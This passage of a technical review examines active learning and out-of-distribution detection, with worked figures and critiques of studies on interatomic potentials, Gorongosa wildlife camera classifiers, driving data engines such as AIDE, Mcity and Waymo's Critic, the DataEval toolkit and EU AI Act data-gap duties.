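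The fixed schedule added thirty times as many examples, so more data cannot explain this advantage. Most of those examples were probably ordinary arrangements that the potential already handled. Timing may also have helped, since the grade triggers a calculation when the simulation starts to reach unfamiliar arrangements, whereas a fixed schedule can add the example too late. Shapeev co-developed the grade and co-wrote the review, so an independent replication would be valuable.

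### Disagreement as a trigger

Disagreement within an ensemble, typically of three to eight potentials, can also trigger DFT calculations. Shuang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Model Accuracy and Data Heterogeneity Shape Uncertainty Quantification*, measure the uncertainty for atom $i$ as the largest deviation of any model's force from the average:

$$U_i = \max_k \big| F_i^{(k)} - \bar F_i \big|$$

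If three models predict forces of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5 eV per ångström (eV/Å) in the same direction, the average is 1.2 and the uncertainty is 0.3. An ångström is a tenth of a nanometre.

The threshold can come from the errors on the training data. Let $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ be the values below which a quarter and three quarters of those errors lie. The program flags an uncertainty above

$$\varepsilon = Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

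With quartiles of 0.02 and 0.04 eV/Å, the threshold is 0.07, so the program would request a DFT calculation for the atom above.

Ensemble disagreement works with any kind of potential, but every additional model must be trained and run, whereas D-optimality needs only one model. Shuang and colleagues found that the share of configurations an ensemble flagged became stable only with at least ten models, rather than the usual five.

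### Steering simulations towards uncertain arrangements

A trigger can only react to arrangements that the simulation reaches. Some important events, such as a proton moving from one part of a molecule to another, are so rare that an ordinary simulation may never produce them. Researchers can make such events more likely by subtracting the potential's uncertainty $u$ from its predicted energy. In simplified form,

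$$E_{\text{steered}}(x) = E(x) - \tau\,u(x)$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the steering. Forces push atoms towards lower energy, so the subtraction draws them towards uncertain arrangements. Suppose two shapes of a molecule are separated by an energy barrier of 0.5 eV and the uncertainty at the top is 0.8 eV. With $\tau = 0.25$, the barrier falls to 0.3 eV if the uncertainty at the starting shape is negligible. Once the training set includes arrangements from the barrier, the uncertainty there shrinks and the simulation moves towards other gaps.

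Chepkasov and colleagues describe one case in which half a nanosecond of steered simulation of the molecule acetylacetone produced 90 proton transfers, while an ordinary simulation at the same temperature produced none.

In *Uncertainty-biased molecular dynamics for learning uniformly accurate interatomic potentials*, Zaverkin, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) varied both the source of the candidates and the way they chose among them. The table shows errors for alanine dipeptide, a small molecule with two stable shapes, averaged over five runs. Selection by uncertainty also took diversity into account.

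| Simulation that supplied the candidates | Selection | Energy error (meV per atom) | Force error (eV/Å) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 300 K | Random | 34.09 | 0.191 |
| Ordinary, 300 K | Uncertainty | 30.29 | 0.149 |
| Ordinary, 1,200 K | Random | 19.83 | 0.116 |
| Ordinary, 1,200 K | Uncertainty | 1.47 | 0.055 |
| Steered, 300 K | Uncertainty | 1.97 | 0.071 |

At room temperature (300 K), choosing by uncertainty reduced the force error by 22%. Steering the simulation as well reduced it by another 52%. Random selection from the hot simulation gave better results than guided selection from the ordinary cold one, because the cold simulation covered only 58% of the relevant range of shapes and a selection rule can only pick arrangements that the simulation produced.

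The rows for 1,200 K show the effect of selection more clearly, because both simulations covered at least 95% of the range. Guided selection still cut the force error by more than half and the energy error by 93%. But extreme heat can destroy some molecules, and developers do not always know which temperature will safely reveal a gap. Steering came close to the best result without raising the temperature.

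The test arrangements in this comparison came from a simulation at 1,200 K, which favours candidates from the same temperature. Zaverkin and colleagues also left out random selection from the steered simulation, so it is unclear how much of the steered result depends on guided selection.

The advantage was smaller for MIL-53(Al), a porous material that expands and contracts. At 600 K and zero pressure, guided selection lowered the force error only from 0.062 to 0.058 eV/Å, and steering lowered it to 0.051. Errors in predicted stress, which determines how the material changes volume, fell much more, from 145 to 91 megapascals with guided selection and to 37 with steering.

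Steering can also push atoms into arrangements that could never occur, especially if the potential's uncertainty estimates are too low. Zaverkin and colleagues therefore calibrate the uncertainty with conformal prediction. They compare predicted uncertainties with actual errors on a separate set of arrangements and calculate a scaling factor. At their stricter setting, the scaled uncertainty should underestimate the error in at most 5% of cases. With a factor of 2.4, for example, an uncertainty of 0.5 eV/Å becomes 1.2 eV/Å. They stop a steered simulation when the scaled uncertainty reaches 1.5 eV/Å. However, the guarantee covers only arrangements from the same distribution as the calibration set, and steering is meant to move the simulation outside that distribution.

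### Comparisons with random selection

Jacobs and colleagues describe a study of FLiBe, a molten salt, in which 600 structures chosen with D-optimality gave about the same error as 1,400 that researchers chose by intuition. This suggests that the method can reduce both calculations and expert effort, although the comparison was with human choices rather than a random sample. The guide also cites a comparison by Vandermause and colleagues on a five-element alloy, in which active learning reached a lower error than random sampling with fewer examples.

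Annevelink and Viswanathan (2023), in *Statistical methods for resolving poor uncertainty quantification in machine learning interatomic potentials*, added a comparison with an ideal selector with access to the true error of every candidate. They computed DFT results for about 1,100 arrangements of liquid lithium in advance, then revealed each result only when a method selected that arrangement. They tested an ensemble, a Gaussian process (a statistical model that supplies its own uncertainty), and a score based on the distance between a candidate's features and those of the training examples. This score is closely related to the nearest-neighbour distance used to detect out-of-distribution images.

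The feature-distance method stopped with almost the same number of training examples as the ideal selector, while the ensemble needed more than twice as many. Each method stopped when it no longer found uncertain candidates, so a small training set can reflect overconfidence rather than good selection. The number of high-error candidates that remain therefore matters too. On a second, more varied dataset of lithium and magnesium, Annevelink and Viswanathan judged the distance method best on both measures.

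Models trained on randomly selected examples improved slowly, and the researchers ended those runs early, so the study doesn't show how many random examples would have matched the guided ones. For liquid lithium, the average error across all candidates looked similar for every method, including random selection, at a given training-set size. Guidance mattered mainly for finding the remaining candidates with large errors.

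Khan, D'Souza and Choyal (2026) got less favourable results in *Active Learning Strategies for Efficient Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials Across Diverse Material Systems*. They trained small neural networks to predict a material's formation energy (the energy released or absorbed when it forms from its elements) from 17 summary features, such as average atomic mass and density. Despite the paper's title, these networks are not potentials that could run a simulation, because they do not use atomic positions and cannot predict forces.

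Khan and colleagues compared random selection with selection by largest ensemble disagreement, by diversity, and by a mixture of the two. The diversity strategy groups similar candidates and takes one from near the centre of each group. Every model ended with 105 labelled materials. These are the average errors, in eV per atom, over five runs for three of the strategies.

| Materials | Random | Uncertainty | Diversity |
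|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 0.262 | 0.278 | 0.261 |
| Silicon | 0.235 | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| Iron | 0.233 | 0.251 | 0.223 |
| Titanium and oxygen | 0.912 | 0.974 | 0.813 |

Uncertainty selection was significantly worse than random selection for carbon and iron. Diversity selection was significantly better only for titanium and oxygen, where it reduced the error by 10.9%. Even there, guessing the average energy of the test materials every time would have been more accurate than the model. None of these differences would remain significant after a standard correction for the study's twelve significance tests. Some of the features, including energy and band gap, also normally come from the kind of calculation that active learning is supposed to avoid.

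This study is weak evidence about interatomic potentials, but it shows why the baseline matters. A material the model is uncertain about can be so unusual that training on it does little to improve predictions for other materials. Chepkasov and colleagues mention a reported case in which random sampling also beat active learning for a real potential, and they attribute such failures to selection rules that favour extreme or distorted atomic arrangements. They conclude that the field lacks a standardised way to show that active learning outperforms a well-chosen random or diversity-based baseline on a measure relevant to the task.

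That conclusion is compatible with the large savings in the lithium simulation and the results for alanine dipeptide. Both are good evidence that guidance helped in those settings. But the lithium baseline followed a fixed schedule, the FLiBe baseline relied on intuition, and Annevelink and Viswanathan cut their random baseline short, so together these results don't give a general estimate of how many DFT calculations guidance saves.

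Actively selected data can also make evaluation misleading. They contain many unusual arrangements by design, so errors on a held-out portion do not represent errors in ordinary use. Chepkasov and colleagues call this active-learning bias. A fair comparison would test every strategy on the same independent arrangements, drawn from the simulations the potential will be used for.

### When the scores underpredict error

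Shuang and colleagues tested ensembles and D-optimality on tungsten. When the training data consisted of deformed crystals, ordinary simulation snapshots and simple defects, D-optimality flagged more than 99% of configurations with new, complex defects. Ensembles missed about 33% of them when comparing energies and 16% when comparing forces.

The researchers then trained on a more uneven mixture of 30 slightly deformed crystals and 30 tiny spheres of tungsten surrounded by empty space. Every test configuration was new by design. D-optimality flagged 75.4% of them, while the ensemble flagged 0.076%.

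Much of this failure came from the ensemble's threshold. The ensemble's errors were tiny on the crystals but large on the spheres. If the lower quartile of the training errors were 0.0001 eV/Å and the upper quartile were 0.1, the threshold formula would give 0.25, two and a half times the upper quartile. Even large disagreement among the ensemble's members about a new defect could then pass as normal. The uncertainty still correlated strongly with the actual force error, so a team could have used the same ensemble productively by ranking the configurations and computing the most uncertain ones.

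D-optimality failed because the active set contains only extreme examples and the grade does not reflect empty space between them. Suppose all the training structures in the earlier two-parameter case lie close to (1, 0) or (0, 1). A candidate at (0.5, 0.5) is unlike any of them, but its grade is only 0.5.

To correct this, Shuang and colleagues divide the training data into groups of similar structures and calculate a grade relative to each group. They keep the lowest grade, so a candidate counts as familiar if it fits at least one group. In one example, a point had a grade of 0.76 relative to the combined data but at least 2.34 relative to every group, so the new method flags it. On a model of fractured tungsten, the method flagged many more atoms along the crack, and these atoms had larger force errors. The reference forces in that test came from another machine-learned potential rather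 than DFT.

Filling one gap can also make the next one harder to detect. In simulations with thousands of atoms, a program may cut out an unfamiliar atom with its surroundings and place them in empty space for the DFT calculation. This creates an artificial surface, where the atoms are so unusual that they can enlarge the volume of the active set. New arrangements inside the material then receive low grades. Shuang and colleagues suggest building the active set only from the atoms at the centre of each cut-out piece.

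Even a correct flag does not guarantee an error. Many atoms with grades above 1 had very accurate predicted forces, while some with grades below 1 had errors of up to 1 eV/Å. Scores for whole configurations tracked errors better than scores for single atoms, which is a reason to compute whole configurations when they are small enough.

### Average error and stable simulations

Researchers usually report a potential's average error on test arrangements, but Jacobs and colleagues warn that a low average does not guarantee a stable simulation. Wrong forces in one rare arrangement can push the atoms into an even stranger one, where the forces are even less accurate, and the errors build up until the simulation crashes.

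Suppose an arrangement that starts this process occurs on average once in a million steps. A random test set of 1,000 arrangements has about a 0.1% chance of containing it. A one-nanosecond simulation with one-femtosecond steps has a million steps and, if the steps were independent, would have about a 63% chance of reaching it. Most simulations could therefore crash even though the potential almost always passes the test.

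The average error can also hide the effect of selection. In another experiment by Podryabinkin and Shapeev, raising the threshold grade for collecting configurations from 1 to 11 reduced the number of DFT calculations from 3,712 to 397. The average force error stayed between about 0.015 and 0.016 eV/Å, but the largest error rose at the highest threshold.

A stable simulation can still give wrong results. Chepkasov and colleagues describe a study by Kang and colleagues in which potentials for 112 materials all had very low test errors, but about 9% of them got rare events qualitatively wrong. For example, the potential for copper iodide failed to reproduce a defect that forms spontaneously, and the potential for another material produced a stable arrangement that does not exist. Adding roughly 300 DFT calculations, chosen for high uncertainty but with a penalty for implausibly high energies,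 corrected both problems.

Shuang and colleagues similarly expect D-optimality to be better at preventing crashes than at reproducing particular properties, because it favours exotic arrangements. For a team studying how quickly lithium ions move through a battery material, Jacobs and colleagues recommend simulating the motion with the potential, extracting the moments when ions jump from one site to another, and recomputing those arrangements with DFT. These jumps may be a tiny fraction of the simulation, but they determine how quickly the ions move.

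## What deployed systems and engineering practice show

DFT can label a flagged arrangement of atoms without human help, but someone usually has to look at a flagged photograph from a wildlife camera or a car. Field studies show how much of this work flagging, labelling and retraining require. They provide weaker evidence on whether guided selection beats random selection, because the teams rarely train a comparison model.

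### New species in front of wildlife cameras

Ecologists leave motion-triggered cameras running for years, and these keep photographing animals that were missing from the classifier's training images, including rare animals and others returning to an area from which they had disappeared. *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used pictures from 60 cameras in Gorongosa National Park, Mozambique, to test a procedure for updating the classifier. *Rethinking human-in-the-loop for artificial augmented intelligence* (Miao and Liu, 2022) used that study to argue that developers should judge such a system by how much human work it saves.

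The cameras took the 630,544 images between 2016 and 2019. They fall into 55 categories, most of them species. The experiment has two "periods", but these are not successive seasons. Miao and colleagues divided the images of 41 common categories at random into two groups and left 15 categories out of the first. Both groups come from the same cameras and years, so the experiment tests the arrival of new species but not a change of season or place. The procedure was as follows:

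1. Train a network on the first group, with 26 categories. Then fine-tune it on images from the 14 categories outside both groups, so that it gives unknown animals a high energy.
2. Compute the energy of every training image in the second group. People label the images above a threshold, and the network's own answers serve as labels for the rest.
3. Retrain on both kinds of label, with a method that strengthens rare categories.

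People had to label 21.3% of the second group. The network's average accuracy was 81.2% over 26 categories before the update and 77.2% over 41 afterwards. The update was an improvement, because the old network would have scored zero on the 15 added categories and averaged about 51% over all 41. The updated network averaged about 82% on the original 26, so learning the new species did not appear to reduce its accuracy on them.

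| Training on the second group | Images people labelled | Accuracy, all 41 categories | Accuracy, 15 new categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged images, ordinary training | 21.3% | 69.2% | 61.2% |
| Full procedure | 21.3% | 77.2% | 68.1% |
| All images, ordinary training | 100% | 75.8% | 63.9% |

The paper's text describes the first row as a result without human labels, but a network trained without them could not have identified 61.2% of the new species. The table describes the row as the procedure without either the network's own labels or the method for rare categories, which makes more sense. If the table is right, those two techniques added eight points and explain why training on a fifth of the human labels could beat training on the full set.

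The averages also give lions, with 42 training images, as much weight as waterbuck, with 17,938. The network trained on all human labels was more accurate on each of the nine most common categories. When categories are weighted by their number of training images, the full procedure, which saves labour, was almost six points less accurate than complete labelling. A park that cares most about rare animals may find that acceptable.

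In the study by Miao and colleagues, people labelled about 23,200 images, of which 1,433 showed new species. A random sample of that size would have contained roughly 400, so the detector found about 3.5 times as many. How much this contributed to the final accuracy is unknown, because the study did not include retraining on an equal number of randomly chosen images. It may not explain all of the accuracy, since labelling randomly chosen examples produced most of the gain in AHA's experiments.

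### What the wildlife labels cost

Miao and colleagues then ran the network on 623,333 new images from the same camera sites. It again flagged 21.3%, or about 133,000. They estimate that one expert needs about 200 working days to label a million images. At that rate, labeling the whole collection would take about 125 days and the flagged images about 27, although flagged images often show dark or half-hidden animals and may take longer. Miao and Liu report a saving of 72%, not the 78.7% of new images left unflagged, because they use the share of validation images on which the updated network was confident.

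Two experts checked a random sample of 1,000 images that the network had accepted and agreed with its answer on 88.6%. At that rate, about 56,000 of the accepted images have wrong labels. Retraining would feed these errors back into the network unless people caught them, so Miao and colleagues recommend regular random checks. They describe retraining on this collection as a possible next step, so the deployment shows that selecting images this way is practical at scale, but not that it made the network more reliable.

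Leopards and African wild dogs appeared in the new images but not in the training data. The leopards had returned on their own, and conservationists had reintroduced the wild dogs. The network flagged 4 of 5 leopard images and 20 of 24 wild dog images. That is a good detection rate, but reviewers would have to look through about 5,500 flagged images for each leopard or wild dog image they found.

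### How driving data engines choose scenes

A data engine is a system that repeatedly selects recordings, labels them and retrains a model. *Mcity Data Engine* (Bogdoll, Ananta and colleagues, 2025) lists proprietary examples at Nvidia, Cruise and Tesla. Academic engines are easier to examine. One on the paper's list uses density to look for rare objects, which is close to using an out-of-distribution score, but many recent ones search with words.

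An example is the engine that Liang, Su and colleagues (2024), in *AIDE*, presented at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition. It works in four steps:

1. A model trained on images and text describes a road scene in words. The engine compares the description with the list of classes that its object detector can name. If the description mentions a scooter and the list does not, the engine has found a gap.
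2. The engine searches unlabelled images for more scooters.
3. Other models draw boxes around the scooters, and the object detector trains on these automatic labels.
4. The engine generates descriptions of varied scenes, which serve to test the updated detector.

This comparison suits semantic shift but could easily miss covariate shift, because a description of a car at night still contains the word "car", which is already on the list. It also misses the gap if the model describes the scooter only as a "vehicle". Bogdoll and colleagues criticise the limited expressiveness of such descriptions and note that people still have to review every prediction of a new category.

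Liang and colleagues simulated new categories with public datasets and reported better performance at lower cost than other ways of training. Such a test can show whether the four steps work together, but not how many gaps the engine would find in a fleet's recordings, because the researchers chose the new categories in advance.

### One round of labelling at real intersections

Bogdoll and colleagues tested their engine on unlabelled video from roadside cameras in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They already knew they wanted to improve the detection of pedestrians and cyclists in distorted fisheye images. The engine can select images by anomaly detection, but here it searched for pedestrians and cyclists with five models that accept text queries. It counted a person or cyclist only if at least three of the five models detected them.

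This filter discarded 56.5% of frames because it found nobody in them. Keeping only frames with several people raised the discarded share to 99.34%. Bogdoll and colleagues present that figure as evidence that the filter works, but a filter that discarded frames at random could discard the same share. The labelling effort is more informative. Labelling 100 frames by hand raised the number of labelled pedestrians and cyclists from 1,260 to 2,352, an increase of 87%, although Bogdoll and colleagues report 106%.

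They then trained a small object detector with and without the new labels. In the table, precision is the share of reported pedestrians and cyclists that are real, and recall is the share of real ones the detector finds. Average precision combines the two over many thresholds. The figures are relative changes from training on the original data alone. Each row is for a version of the network saved at a different point in training.

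| Version chosen for | Average precision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average precision | +17.5% | +4.2% | −2.5% |
| Highest recall | −9.9% | −39.2% | +26.1% |
| Balance across thresholds and at one threshold | +14.5% | −6.1% | +12.8% |

Bogdoll and colleagues recommend the last version. It finds more pedestrians but raises some additional false alarms, which is a reasonable tradeoff at an intersection. These results exclude the labels of 772 people in dense crowds. With those labels included, the best gain in average precision was only 6.9%, so adding more correct labels did not increase the gain.

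The researchers used a fifth of the combined old and new data for validation, so the selected frames affected both training and testing. They also chose each version of the network using the same images on which they reported its results. They did not train a second network on 100 random frames for comparison. Random frames would have contained fewer people, so the filter probably helped, but the experiment does not measure how much.

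### What Waymo reports about its fleet

The self-driving car company Waymo selects scenes by how well the car drove. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025), large "teacher" models analyse driving behaviour and produce training signals for smaller "student" models. The students search driving logs for interesting or problematic scenes and give feedback on driving quality. Waymo calls this system the Critic and describes it as part of a "flywheel" of continuous improvement.

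Out-of-distribution scores can flag night scenes that the model handles well. The Critic addresses this weakness by looking for bad driving instead. But a bad manoeuvre alone does not show whether the training data lacked the situation or the planning software made a poor choice in a familiar one, and only a gap in the training data calls for new kinds of data.

In August 2026, Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reported that the company drew its lessons from its first 200 million autonomous miles. In that account, Waymo (2026) concedes that no fleet can find every rare event on the road. It relies on closed-loop simulation to discover and test some of those events first. The surrounding traffic in these simulations reacts to the car. If the simulated car brakes, for example, the car behind it must respond, whereas a replayed recording would continue unchanged.

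These are company claims about how the process works. They make it plausible that a large fleet can run such a loop continuously, but they don't measure how much the Critic's selection adds compared with choosing scenes at random.

### Detection as a step in data engineering

DataEval, an open-source toolkit for examining datasets, makes some of these checks available to teams without their own data engine. Its documentation page *Out of distribution data* recommends detection for monitoring a deployed system, finding corrupted inputs, and finding relevant classes or subclasses that are missing from the training data.

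The toolkit offers scores based on reconstruction error and on distance to the nearest training examples. Its developers suggest using the distance score to spot rare species in wildlife pictures, if a well-trained network supplies the features. They also warn that models are likely to deteriorate quickly if much of their input is unfamiliar.

DataEval's tutorial *Identify out-of-distribution samples*, listed under both monitoring and data engineering, fits detectors to handwritten digits from 0 to 7 and tests them on 8s and 9s. Each threshold should accept about 95% of familiar digits. The variational autoencoder in the table encodes each input as a probability distribution. The mixture models add a score for how well an encoded input fits one of several clusters.

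| Detector | New digits flagged | Familiar digits flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, by angle | 37.0% | 4.8% |
| Nearest neighbours, by straight-line distance | 21.8% | 4.2% |
| Autoencoder | 27.4% | 7.3% |
| Autoencoder with mixture model | 16.3% | 5.7% |
| Variational autoencoder with mixture model | 14.9% | 5.3% |
| Variational autoencoder | 4.8% | 6.1% |

The best detector missed 63% of the new digits. The variational autoencoder flagged new digits less often than familiar ones, so a team following its flags would have found fewer 8s and 9s than one picking images at random. The tutorial's written summary gives detection rates of 40–50% for both nearest-neighbour methods, higher than those in its printed results. The developers stress that they trained each network for only three rounds and that better networks could change the ranking.

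DataEval can flag out-of-distribution inputs, which is the first step of the loop, but the team has to do the rest. The tutorial ends once the detectors have scored their inputs, and the documentation does not claim that labelling flagged inputs and retraining will improve a model.

### Data gaps in EU law

The EU's AI Act will soon require some developers to look for data gaps. Article 10 covers the data that providers use to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Its second paragraph requires practices for identifying "relevant data gaps or shortcomings" that prevent compliance with the Act, and for working out how to address them. The data must also be sufficiently representative for the system's purpose and, where that purpose requires it, reflect the place and setting of use.

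Article 10 does not prescribe a detection method. A provider could run an out-of-distribution detector on inputs from a pilot project, count its examples by region and age group, or ask experts what is missing. The article does not set a threshold for a detector or require a comparison with randomly selected data. It also does not specify how to fill a gap, so a provider might collect real examples or, as in the medical experiments, generate some.

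These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start dates for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, including recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Self-driving cars come under separate vehicle-approval rules, so Article 10 does not bind their developers directly.

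### Gaps that raise no flags

A team can count its detector's flags and the hours spent on them, but it has no record of the gaps the detector misses. In the wildlife experiment, these gaps are visible because people had already labelled the second group. The detector flagged 75.7% of the images from the 15 new categories. It had flagged 90.1% of the validation images from the 14 categories used for fine-tuning, but it had already trained on other images of the same animals. Testing only on those 14 categories would have overestimated how well the detector finds new ones.

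The detector also missed some species more often than others. It flagged 157 of 165 images of slender mongooses but only 48 of 99 images of samango monkeys. The training data already included another monkey, the vervet, so the network may have represented the two similarly. In all, the detector missed about 460 images of new species, which entered the next round of training labeled as other categories. The procedure revised these automatic labels during training, which may have corrected some of them.

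In the Ann Arbor test, the five search models each found between 25% and 44% of the pedestrians and cyclists in the labelled data. If their misses were independent, three or more models would agree on only about 19% of those people. Models tend to find the same easy cases, so the true share is probably higher, but someone crossing alone in poor light could easily fail to get three votes. The preference for frames with several people would exclude that scene even if all five models detected the person.

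Checking a random sample of accepted inputs works well for finding common errors but often misses rare gaps. The detector missed five of the leopard and wild dog images, which were among the roughly 490,000 images it accepted. The experts' sample of 1,000 had roughly a 1% chance of containing any of them. For a 95% chance, the experts would have had to check about 221,000 images, more than the detector had flagged.

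Records made without the detector can help identify missing training data. Conservationists knew they had released wild dogs, so they could have added pictures of them to the training set before a camera photographed one. A self-driving car team might similarly check sales figures for new kinds of vehicle. Simulation is another option. A Waymo spokeswoman told Transport Topics that the company's new simulator can explore situations its fleet has never observed. The simulator can still omit a situation that neither its developers nor its training data suggested.
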